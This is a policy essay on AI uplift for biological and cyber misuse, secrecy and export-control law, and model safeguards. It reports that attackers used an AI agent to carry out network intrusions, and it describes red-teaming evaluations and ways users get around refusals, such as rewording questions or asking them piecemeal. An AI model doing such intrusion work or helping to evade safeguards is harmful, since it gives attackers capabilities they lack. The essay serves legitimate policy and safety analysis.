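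A review like those journals give papers would probably have missed this danger, because the attackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools and so needed little secret knowledge. The model did work that would otherwise have required a team of experienced hackers. The Fink committee's argument that the techniques were already in print is weaker when a model can carry them out for people who lack the time or skill.

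The consultant comparison explains the response better. Anthropic could see the accounts, and over ten days it banned them as it identified them and notified the affected organisations. No provider could have done this if the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers. But Claude acted more like a contractor who breaks into the building than a consultant who explains how locks work. Someone who hires out contractors has to check who the client is, and also supervise the contractors and decide which keys they carry.

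The evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the agent and could see only the part of the campaign that used Claude. The agent made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. Its reports included passwords that did not work and public information described as secret, so the operators had to check its results. Models have improved considerably since September 2025, so this obstacle may already be smaller.

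In science, King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes four kinds of system by how much of the work they do:

- An AI scientific assistant helps with tasks such as literature searches and data analysis, under close human direction.
- An agentic scientific system plans and carries out research on computers in many steps.
- A self-driving laboratory chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments within a defined field.
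- An AI Scientist also forms hypotheses and revises them in the light of its results.

Machines that run experiments are older than today's language models. King's robot scientist Adam studied yeast genetics. It chose experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots and updated its estimates of which hypotheses were true. Later systems used language models. One of them, Coscientist, designed and performed chemistry tasks. King warns that AI Scientists could "connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions".

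An agent connected to an automated laboratory might operate the equipment and supply some of the skill that a reader of the airborne influenza papers lacks. But King thinks human scientists still have a better practical understanding of experiments, and someone would have to provide the virus, or the DNA to make it.

Agents therefore give a larger role to the people who control laboratories, DNA orders and payments, because these people can refuse a job even when they know nothing about the model behind it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that only trusted institutions should have access to AI scientists doing sensitive research, through monitored cloud services that check identities and keep detailed records. An unauthorised or dangerous request would end access immediately and lead to a search for the people responsible.

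The paper acknowledges the arguments that such restrictions concentrate power and that wide access could speed up work on countermeasures. It leaves open how best to organise the collaboration. Its cloud controls also would not restrict an agent running on downloaded weights. Only the laboratory that owns the robots and the company that receives the DNA order would then be left to carry out checks.

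## How much dangerous knowledge do deployed models supply?

A safeguard that stops a model from giving dangerous help is useful only if that help would have made an attack more likely. If attackers can already find the information they need but fail because they lack skill or materials, refusing to answer them achieves little.

The evidence so far is mixed. Leading models answer difficult virology questions better than most virologists, and trained biologists report that the newest models save them a lot of time. But in the only large trial in a working laboratory, beginners with access to mid-2025 models were no more likely to complete the work than beginners with only the internet.

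### Two weapons programmes that failed

Laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully get from written instructions. A step in a protocol may be to continue once the cells look healthy, but a student has to learn what healthy cells look like from a colleague or from repeated failed cultures.

The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Before that attack, it had spent years working on biological weapons. It had money, laboratories and members with science degrees, and could read the same journals as anyone else. Yet its attempts to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax caused no known deaths.

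Lack of practical skill partly explains Aum's failure. But the anthrax strain that the cult sprayed in Tokyo in 1993 was harmless, and if its members did not realise this, a well-informed adviser could simply have told them. Because the group may also have lacked ordinary knowledge, its failure is weaker evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge than people often assume.

Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme relied entirely on open literature, according to RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*. The invasion of Afghanistan in late 2001 broke up the programme before anyone could find out whether the published methods were enough.

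Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, make the sceptics' case by describing a biological attack as a series of steps. Someone forms an intention and an idea, turns the idea into biological data such as a genome, turns the data into a living organism, grows and tests it, and spreads it. Information helps most with the early steps. The paper cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and materials for the later steps.

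That number can also support the opposite conclusion. If so few people could carry out an attack today, a model that brought even a small fraction of the world's biology graduates up to their level would multiply the number of potential attackers.

### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is how much a model adds to a person's ability to do something harmful, beyond what other available sources provide, so measuring it requires a comparison. In an early classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students used chatbots to identify possible pandemic pathogens within an hour. Peppin and colleagues point out that the exercise had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not show whether the chatbots had added anything.

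The cheapest way to measure a model's dangerous knowledge is a question benchmark, a fixed set of questions that researchers put to both models and experts. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about problems that arise in laboratory work, sometimes with images, so it comes closer to testing tacit knowledge than a textbook exam does. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the best model in the original study scored 43.8 per cent, while virologists scored 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. Claude Mythos 5 scored 56 per cent in June 2026, according to Anthropic.

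Experts who know what to ask write benchmark questions, but a beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter or notice when an answer is wrong.

*ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on biology tasks that involve several steps and software tools. Leading models matched or exceeded human experts. In a laboratory check, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a liquid-handling robot followed to assemble DNA correctly. This suggests that a robot may make some manual skill unnecessary, though it does not show that a model can teach that skill.

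A second method is expert red-teaming, in which specialists act as attackers and rate the model's help. They can consider every stage of an attack, including stages that would be too dangerous to carry out. But the results depend on the judgement of a few people, and nobody can test whether their plans would work.

Controlled trials compare people who have a model with people who do not. Two early trials, by RAND with 45 participants and by OpenAI with 100, compared plans or answers about biological threats and found no statistically significant improvement with a model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), beginners worked on eight sets of computer-based problems. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

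These results don't establish a trend, because the tasks changed along with the models. Answering a difficult question correctly is also different from writing a workable plan. In Zhang's study, the models often scored higher alone than the beginners using them did, which suggests that the beginners could have done even better.

### A trial in a working laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of language-model assistance with laboratory work. Earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

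The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks together modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy.

Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. They received a goal, a fully equipped laboratory, and a list of supplies that included many they did not need. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

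Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is no evidence that the models made people less likely to succeed. But the researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 40 per cent with models and 19 per cent without.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell task, 68.8 per cent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The people with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Their group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the tasks.

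Because so few people finished the core tasks, the researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so it included the possibility that access made success less likely. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

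### What held the beginners back

Some findings fit the tacit-knowledge argument well. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because people can learn things from watching someone's hands that they can't learn from text. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models also lost some confidence in them, while people without models became more convinced that they were missing out.

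Other findings are hard to explain by a lack of hands-on skill. The researchers had expected the cell task to be hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the participants with only the internet completed it. Joining DNA proved much harder than expected. Participants had to choose the right fragments and supplies, and the models often suggested wrong ones. These were errors in written knowledge, which a more accurate model could correct.

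The trial could also have missed a real effect. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

Some conditions in the trial made the work easier than a real attack would be, and others made it harder. The participants had a laboratory and supplies that an attacker would have to obtain, and they did each task separately instead of completing one project from start to finish. But they could not study at home or ask anyone for advice, and they had only four hours of training in using the models. Four in ten of the participants with models never uploaded an image for the model to examine.

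### What the trial says about later models

The result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to estimate how many beginners would complete the core tasks. They included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. These were the median forecasts:

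| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, although they knew the work best. They may have forgotten how hard it was to learn. The sample included only 17 virologists, but the result is a reason to be cautious when a specialist says that a model's advice would be enough for a beginner.

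The trial provides a baseline, though it cannot show how much the models of late 2026 would help. One of the trial's authors explains in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that experts had disagreed about how well beginners would do even without AI. If a later trial found that models raised success by, say, 15 percentage points, researchers could compare that result with this trial's.

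Higher benchmark scores since 2025 are a poor substitute for a new trial. Models already outscored virologists when the trial began, but this did little to help beginners in the lab, so a further rise in the same scores may not help much more. However, better sequence analysis could remove one of the obstacles the participants faced.

No later laboratory trial of similar size appears to have been published. The newest human study, in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), tested only written plans. Beginners had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using either Reflection's new Beam model or Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model offers beginners material uplift.

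That conclusion goes further than the evidence allows. The trial compared Beam only with Kimi K3, so it could show whether Beam adds to what Kimi K3 already provides, but not how much either model adds to an internet search. Reflection also acknowledges that the sample was small and included a significant outlier, which is more a reason for uncertainty than for reassurance. The company is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

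### What Anthropic found in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that quick tests of biological knowledge no longer settled how dangerous a model was, and described this as a "zone of ambiguity". The company had supported a long laboratory trial in the hope of a clearer answer, but those results were ambiguous too. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

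The company therefore treats its leading models as having reached CB-1, the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make known weapons, although it is not fully confident that they have. It did so for Claude Mythos 5 in June, Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. It made these decisions to apply safeguards, not because it had found that beginners can now build weapons.

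Anthropic found it harder to decide whether Mythos 5 had reached CB-2, the threshold for replacing world-leading specialists in work on new weapons. In the system card, a report published with the model, the company concluded that it had not, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than before. Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up a well-funded team of experts and materially improve the team's chances of developing a novel weapon.

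The strongest evidence came from a defensive exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the pairs included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the other three pairs outperformed all of them. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

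The model did less well in the tests of attack planning. Five three-person teams used it to develop catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. The model rarely came up with anything new, recovered poorly from mistakes, and sometimes carried out a flawed plan after noticing the flaw. Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether the designs would work.

In September Anthropic repeated the rice exercise with Mythos 5.1, a modestly more capable model. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, although graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. With only five or six teams in each exercise, chance could easily explain the change. Both results suggest that a biologist with a good model can get close to a specialist's work on paper.

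Ratings by individual experts varied even more. On a scale from 0 to 4, two chemists rated the help from Mythos 5.1 as comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. The biologists' median was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. No expert in Anthropic's tests has given any model a 4, the score for insights that few people in the world could provide. Anthropic again concluded that the model was below CB-2, but still kept extra restrictions on biology research.

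### Why the same evidence reassures some people and alarms others

Sceptics can point out that models do well on tests and people predict they will help attackers, but the measured help consistently turns out to be small. Peppin and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the available studies did not support the popular concern, and the laboratory trial later provided better evidence for their view. Anthropic accepts part of this argument and gives less weight to impressive test results because AI tends to perform worse in real conditions.

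But most of the sceptics' evidence concerns beginners and older models. Peppin and colleagues relied on studies of GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and most of those studies involved the same contractor. They did not claim that more capable models would be equally harmless.

People who are more worried argue that the importance of tacit knowledge has been exaggerated. Chan and colleagues describe a claim, from one analysis, that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Accurate guidance doesn't guarantee that the user would succeed, but inaccurate advice was one of the main problems in the 2025 trial, so the claim would matter if other researchers confirmed it.

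They can also argue that the trial studied the wrong people. Someone with a university course in biology can ask better questions than a beginner and is more likely to notice a bad answer. Anthropic found that its models gave more help to users with more expertise. A trial of trained biologists in a laboratory would test this directly. But METR's author expects such studies to be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in new research is hard to define.

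The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study changed their estimates only a little when they learned the result. Their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Their median estimate was 0.7 per cent if a future trial found that 25 per cent of beginners succeeded with models and 5 per cent without. They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7 per cent of the group with models would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent if it were repeated in 2030.

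METR's author concludes that, whichever side is right, companies should have safeguards ready before a trial shows that they are needed. Safeguards take months to build, and developers released four new leading models while the 2025 trial, which cost $1.9 million, was running. He also proposes running new trials about twice a year. His proposal would work only for models whose safeguards the developer can still tighten after release, which excludes open-weight models.

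## What do secrecy and export-control law suggest about model refusals?

Governments have long restricted dangerous knowledge by classifying their own documents, making one whole subject secret by law, requiring licences to send know-how abroad, and banning people from helping certain groups or weapons programmes. The bans on helping are the closest match to a model's refusal, because they can apply even when all the information is public. But they depend mainly on who gets the help and why, while most refusals depend on what the user asks.

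### Four ways to control knowledge

**Classification** covers a government's own information. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 (2009) lets authorised officials classify information that the government owns, produces or controls, if its release could damage national security. People need a security clearance and a work-related reason to see classified information. Officials cannot normally classify the results of a biologist who works independently of the government, however dangerous those results are.

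The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a category of **restricted data**, which includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, whoever produces it, unless the government has declassified it. *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979), a newspaper column by a lawyer who wrote about the press, explains that the government does not have to show that anyone had already classified the information or leaked it. On this reading, a physicist who works out a bomb design at home has created a secret. No similar US law covers biological weapons.

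**Export control** applies to technology as well as goods. Passing on controlled know-how by speech, writing or data is called intangible technology transfer. In 2002, the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate controls on chemical and biological exports, decided to cover such transfers (Enemark, 2017, *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*). European Union (EU) rules likewise treat an email or phone call to someone outside the EU as a possible export.

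An export can also happen inside the country. Suppose a scientist at a company in Boston explains the company's unpublished method for producing a listed pathogen to a colleague who is a foreign citizen without permanent residence. US rules treat the conversation as a "deemed export" to the colleague's country, and the company may need a licence. The rules for military technology work similarly. J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, received a four-year prison sentence in 2009, partly because he had given Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to data from a US Air Force drone project.

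**Controls on technical assistance** restrict the act of helping. US export regulations prohibit Americans from supporting a biological weapons programme anywhere without a licence, even if the goods or technology involved would not need one. The EU's current regulation, from 2021, can require a licence for instruction, advice or training connected with such weapons, but exempts help that only passes on public information or basic research.

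### United States v. The Progressive

In February 1979 the American political magazine *The Progressive* asked the Department of Energy to check the accuracy of an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland. The article explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials replied that much of it was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued to stop publication.

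The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the information. The government disputed this for some of the information and said the main danger was in explaining certain concepts together for the first time.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin sided with the government. He said the article contained ideas that he could not find in public sources. He added that even where the facts were public, Morland had needed expertise to tell which ones mattered, ask the right questions and make the right guesses.

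Warren thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists, but that it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. To show how long a dead end can last, he described a French team in the 1930s that left a now elementary step out of its equation for a nuclear chain reaction. Other physicists took about a year to notice the omission.

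Warren then compared the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, but a later court could correct the error. Wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. He also saw no reason the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

The Federation of American Scientists had urged the two sides to settle out of court, warning that other technologies, such as genetic engineering, could lead to similar disputes. Warren offered both sides a panel of five mediators, but they did not agree to it. On 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction, which temporarily banned publication.

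An investigator for the American Civil Liberties Union then found technical reports on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, the government's weapons laboratory. According to EBSCO, the government reclassified the reports and closed the library. Both sides agreed that one report revealed all three concepts that the government called the essential secret.

In a second opinion, also called *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Warren still refused to lift the ban. He ruled that officials had declassified the reports by mistake, so the reports had never legally entered the public domain. Recent newspaper and magazine articles had only touched on the concepts speculatively, whereas Morland's account was accurate and complete. This reasoning may be sound law, but it is little help in judging whether the secret was safe, because Warren could not tell whether foreign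 scientists or spies had read the reports while they were on the shelves.

Physicists at Argonne, another government laboratory, listed public sources for the secret in a letter to a senator. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers then printed it. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, the government gave up after other newspapers published the information, and the magazine ran the article in November 1979. No higher court decided whether the ban was lawful, so the case is a weak precedent.

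The lawsuit may also have helped to spread the secret. By going to court, the government confirmed that Morland's account was largely right, which readers could not have known from the article alone. A model's refusals can reveal information in a similar way if a user rewords a question several times and notices which version the model refuses.

### Published information and fundamental research

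Export rules exclude most science, because they would be unworkable for universities if every lecture and paper needed a licence. Charatsis quotes the two main EU exclusions in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*. One covers information "in the public domain", which means that someone has made it available without restrictions on its further dissemination. The other covers basic scientific research, which is work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective".

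The American exclusions are wider. "Fundamental research" includes both basic and applied research, provided that scientists would ordinarily publish the results and share them broadly. The exclusion for published information also covers manuscripts submitted to a journal.

The American approach goes back to the Cold War, when officials worried that open science was helping the Soviet Union. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson concluded that open scientific communication accounted for only a small part of the technology the Soviet Union was acquiring. In 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the policy of open fundamental research that the Fink committee later endorsed. Under the directive, agencies should consider whether to classify federally funded research before they award the money, and they may not restrict unclassified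 research or its publication unless a statute allows it.

Most dual-use biology is unclassified but sensitive, a category for which the directive leaves little room. The U.S. Government's July 2026 policy on high-risk research does allow for this category. It directs research institutions to avoid releasing information that compromises national security, and does not limit this to classified information.

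Both exclusions can also become circular. Discussing the Dutch case, Export Law Blog asked whether publishing sensitive work is enough to make it fundamental research. If it is, a scientist could escape the controls by publishing quickly. Otherwise, scientists need another way to tell which work is fundamental, and according to the blog there is no easy one.

### The Dutch case over the H5N1 paper

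Ron Fouchier's paper on an H5N1 influenza virus that spread through the air between ferrets tested both EU exclusions. In March 2012 the Dutch health minister told parliament that Fouchier would need an export permit to send the details outside the EU, as CIDRAP News reported in *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). The EU's control list included the virus and the technology for producing it, and the paper was going to *Science*, an American journal.

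Many Dutch officials wanted to block the paper but had no law designed for the purpose, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The government later acknowledged in a letter to the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2015) that Fouchier learned of the export licence requirement very late. If he had sent the paper without a licence, he could have faced up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

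Fouchier applied under protest on 24 April and received the licence three days later. In a 2012 letter to the Tweede Kamer, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, the responsible minister, Henk Bleker, wrote that he had taken into account the favourable advice of the US biosecurity board, the NSABB. Fouchier's employer, Erasmus Medical Center, then challenged the licence requirement, and the district court in Haarlem ruled in September 2013.

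Fouchier's side argued that the methods had been in print since 2000, that scientists had already identified the mutations in earlier pandemic viruses, and that Fouchier had only used public information systematically. The court replied that he had taken steps and made choices that led to entirely new results. It treated *Science*'s willingness to publish the paper as further evidence of this.

His side also argued that the project was basic research into how influenza spreads through the air. The court held that making H5N1 transmissible between mammals was a practical goal. It added that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic, because letting them do so would undermine the Netherlands' duty to prevent the spread of biological weapons. The court accepted that licensing could delay science but considered preventing proliferation more important.

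The court's argument about novelty is too broad. Journals publish papers because the results are new, so by this test hardly any research would be in the public domain before publication. The exclusion would then protect people who repeat a published result, but not the scientist who first publishes it.

In mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the judgment without deciding any of these questions. The court said the case should never have been heard, because Fouchier had received his licence and suffered no loss. Van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, a presentation to a meeting on the biological weapons treaty, said the legal basis for licensing publications was still unclear. The government kept its position, telling the Dutch House of Representatives after the appeal that researchers must check before publishing whether they need an export licence.

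The European Society for Virology (2015) pointed out that nobody knew whether Fouchier could have published in a European journal without a licence. Formally, he might have been allowed to, since the paper would not have left the EU at first, although readers everywhere could have downloaded it within minutes. Charatsis notes that an editor in one country may send a manuscript to peer reviewers in several others, and that the rules do not make clear whether the author or the editor is the exporter each time. The society estimated that Dutch scientists alone publish about 100 papers a year with information on listed pathogens.

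Enemark mainly objects that the government could only refuse the licence or allow full publication, although it could not be confident which was better. He proposes a third choice, a permit to send the complete findings to named scientists who need them. The government would also share the findings and the list of recipients with every country in the Biological Weapons Convention, so that none would suspect a secret weapons programme. His plan limits who can read the paper rather than what it contains, much as an AI company does when it gives vetted biologists a less restricted model.

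### Can public facts add up to a secret?

Morland and Fouchier both argued that their material was already public, and when a model refuses a request, the user can argue the same. If every fact in the answer is in a library, the model may seem to have no reason to withhold the answer.

A company does not need a legal theory to refuse, because the First Amendment limits what the US government can do to speakers and does not generally oblige a private company to answer questions. A refusal is the provider's own decision, like an editor turning down an article, whereas the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing. The freedom to refuse does not show that refusing does any good.

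US Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. For example, a report of fuel deliveries to one military base might be harmless, but a table of deliveries to a dozen bases could show where an operation is about to begin.

Enemark similarly argues that a research paper gathers and organizes scattered information for readers who might otherwise need a lot of time and skill to do this themselves. A language model does the same for anyone who asks. It can also leave out the dead ends, which was the kind of help that worried Warren most.

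The argument has limits. Enemark cites research on weapons programmes showing that management and organisation strongly affect whether a group can use what it knows, and neither is easy to pass on in writing. In the 2025 laboratory trial, having models to assemble information did not make beginners better at completing the core tasks. Honest users also most often want a model to compile information, as literature reviews and lectures do, so a provider that treated every useful summary of microbiology as sensitive could offer little to a biology student.

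In the *Progressive* case, the government asked the court to compare what earlier sources had revealed with the practical effect of the new article. This is essentially a test of uplift, and a provider can apply it to a model's answer. A refusal makes most sense when putting the facts together takes expertise the user probably lacks, and when nobody has published an equally clear account. Once a good account is freely available, a refusal achieves much less, as the government found when it tried to block the article in 1979.

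This test also explains why a model might answer separate questions about a pathogen but refuse to combine the answers into a plan. A patient user can still ask the questions one at a time and combine the answers alone. Doing so takes some of the same skill that Warren saw in Morland, so the refusal hinders people who lack that skill but does little to stop an expert.

### Expert advice and Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project

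A US law makes it a crime to give "material support" to foreign groups that the government has designated as terrorist organisations. Material support includes "expert advice or assistance", meaning advice based on scientific, technical or other specialised knowledge, and training, which the law defines as teaching a specific skill rather than general knowledge. The maximum sentence is normally 20 years in prison.

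The Humanitarian Law Project, an American human rights group, wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which the US had designated a terrorist organization, how to settle disputes peacefully under international law and how to petition the United Nations. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government could prohibit this. The majority reasoned that even peaceful help could free a group's resources for violence or make it appear more legitimate. The dissenting justices did not think the government had shown that teaching peaceful advocacy would assist terrorism.

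Anyone can read about international law in a library, but that was no defence, because the ban was on giving expert help to a particular recipient. People could still write about the same subjects for the general public, or argue in favour of the PKK, as long as they acted independently of the group.

A chatbot's answer is more like this kind of advice than like a magazine article, because the model prepares it for one person. But the material support law applies only if the helper knows that the group is designated or engages in terrorism. Similarly, a 1999 law against teaching people to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction applies only if the teacher intends the lesson to help with a violent crime or knows that the learner intends to commit one.

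An AI company that has only an email address for a user rarely knows either thing. The *Holder* decision therefore strongly supports refusing a known member of a terrorist group, whatever the question, but gives much less support for refusing an anonymous student. When a model refuses the student because of the subject, the company is using the question in place of knowledge about the person. This is reasonable if few honest people need to ask the question. Otherwise, finding out who the user is would be fairer and probably more effective.

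### Are model weights and answers controlled technology?

The United States came close to controlling model weights as technology in 2025. That January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs most export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule put model weights on the control list if the model was closed-weight and had been trained with at least 10^26 computing operations.

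Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that nobody could send these weights to countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia. In most other countries, only companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could store them, in data centres that met strict security standards. The rule thus treated weights much like a dangerous material, as something a thief or hostile government might copy. Its entry for weights did not limit what a hosted model could tell a user.

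The rule exempted open-weight models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, it also exempted any closed model weaker than the most advanced open-weight model. The same reasoning applies to published information, because controlling a model achieves little if anyone can download a better one. As open-weight models improved, the control would have covered fewer closed models.

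Companies never had to comply with the rule. In May 2025, two days before most of its requirements would have taken effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation. The bureau promised a formal repeal and a replacement. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that the bureau had not specifically addressed the control on weights.

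The formal repeal seems to have been slow. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, whether the announcement counted as a rule in its own right. The law firm Pillsbury, which described her request, said companies were left to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. The United States appears to have written a control on model weights and then chosen not to enforce it, although a replacement may have followed in 2026.

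The EU's control list does not appear to have an entry for model weights, but a model built specially to develop or produce a listed item might still count as controlled software or technology.

Neither the US nor the EU appears to have a special export rule for a model's answers, so the general definitions apply. These depend on what the information is, not on whether a person or a machine wrote it. An answer that repeats a published paper should fall under the exclusion for public information. An answer that gives a new and specific way to produce a listed pathogen might not, since nobody has published it. The Haarlem court reasoned that known methods had led to a new result, which would support controlling such an answer, but its judgment no longer stands.

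Under the deemed export rule, a provider in California could need a licence to give an answer containing export-controlled technology to a foreign student in the next town. Most providers do not know their users' citizenship, which would make the rule difficult to follow. Refusing avoids this problem, so a company may have a legal reason to refuse some questions even if it thinks the user is honest.

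### How a refusal policy differs

| | Who decides? | What list applies? | Does the recipient's identity matter? | What appeal exists? | What penalty follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Authorised officials | Categories in an executive order | Yes, readers need clearance and a reason | Declassification review, then an appeal panel | Loss of clearance or job, or prison |
| Restricted data | Congress, through the definition; officials apply it | Nuclear weapons and the materials for them | Yes, readers need clearance | Declassification review; courts, as in the *Progressive* case | A ban on publication, or prison |
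| Export control | Licensing officials | A detailed public list of goods and technology | Yes, including nationality, location and intended use | Appeal to the agency; courts in some countries | Fines or prison |
| Control of assistance | Lawmakers and officials | Weapons uses or designated groups | Yes, this is often the main test | Courts | Fines or prison |
| Refusal policy | The company | The company's own rules, often only partly public | Sometimes, for vetted users | Usually none for a single refusal | No answer, or a closed account |

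Companies' freedom to decide alone what their models refuse is easier to accept because a refusal is a mild restriction. A wrongly refused user can try a textbook, a colleague or another model, whereas Morland and Fouchier faced the threat of prison. The case for outside oversight is stronger if the leading companies all refuse the same questions, because the effect on an honest researcher is then closer to that of a government ban. Even governments find independent oversight hard to arrange. After the Fouchier dispute, the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences recommended a permanent expert commission to advise on dual-use research, but the government preferred to rely on its own offices.

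Export-control lists are also more precise than refusal policies. A Dutch virologist can look up H5N1 on the EU list before starting an experiment, although Fouchier's experience shows that people may not think to look. Users often learn what a model will not discuss only when it refuses a request. Companies have a reason to be vague, because an exact description of the limits would help attackers plan around them.

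Appeals matter most to people with a real need, such as a vaccine researcher whose routine questions a model keeps refusing. Fouchier's case shows that a formal right to appeal may not settle much. His side litigated for three years without getting an answer, because he had already received what he asked for. A quick review that leads to vetted access would help the vaccine researcher more than a ruling on whether the original refusal was correct.

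Secrecy and export-control laws mainly punish whoever discloses the information, which gives scientists and companies a strong reason to be careful. A refusal policy instead penalizes the user, who loses the answer or the account. If the model discloses too much, the company faces no penalty under its own policy.

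## Do misuse safeguards on deployed models belong in the third category?

Misuse safeguards on deployed models mostly belong in the third category. A person who asks a chatbot how to make a weapon usually has an account and permission to ask questions. If the chatbot answers, nobody has stolen anything, and any harm comes from how the knowledge is used, as when someone misuses a published paper. The category fits less well when the model does the harmful work itself, for example by breaking into a computer network. The safeguards also work quite differently from dual-use review, but this difference matters more for how to oversee them than for how to classify them.

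### How the safeguards work

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts safeguards into five groups by what they do. Some limit a model's knowledge, some shape its responses, some detect and block misuse, and some control who may use the model. Others help outsiders, such as companies that make DNA, improve their own defences. Only refusal training and automatic screening of questions and answers appeared in every member's safety policy.

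A developer can start before training by using keyword filters and classifiers to remove hazardous material, such as detailed protocols for engineering pathogens, from the training data. However, the same virology helps a model assist with vaccines, and a model may also work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless sources.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model may not last if the developer publishes the weights. One academic group built an open model of genomes and left viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi out of its training data. Other scientists reversed the effect of this exclusion within weeks. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* that the exclusion had done little to reduce real-world risk. Excluding data would work better if the data were hard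 to obtain. More than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on sensitive biological training data, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

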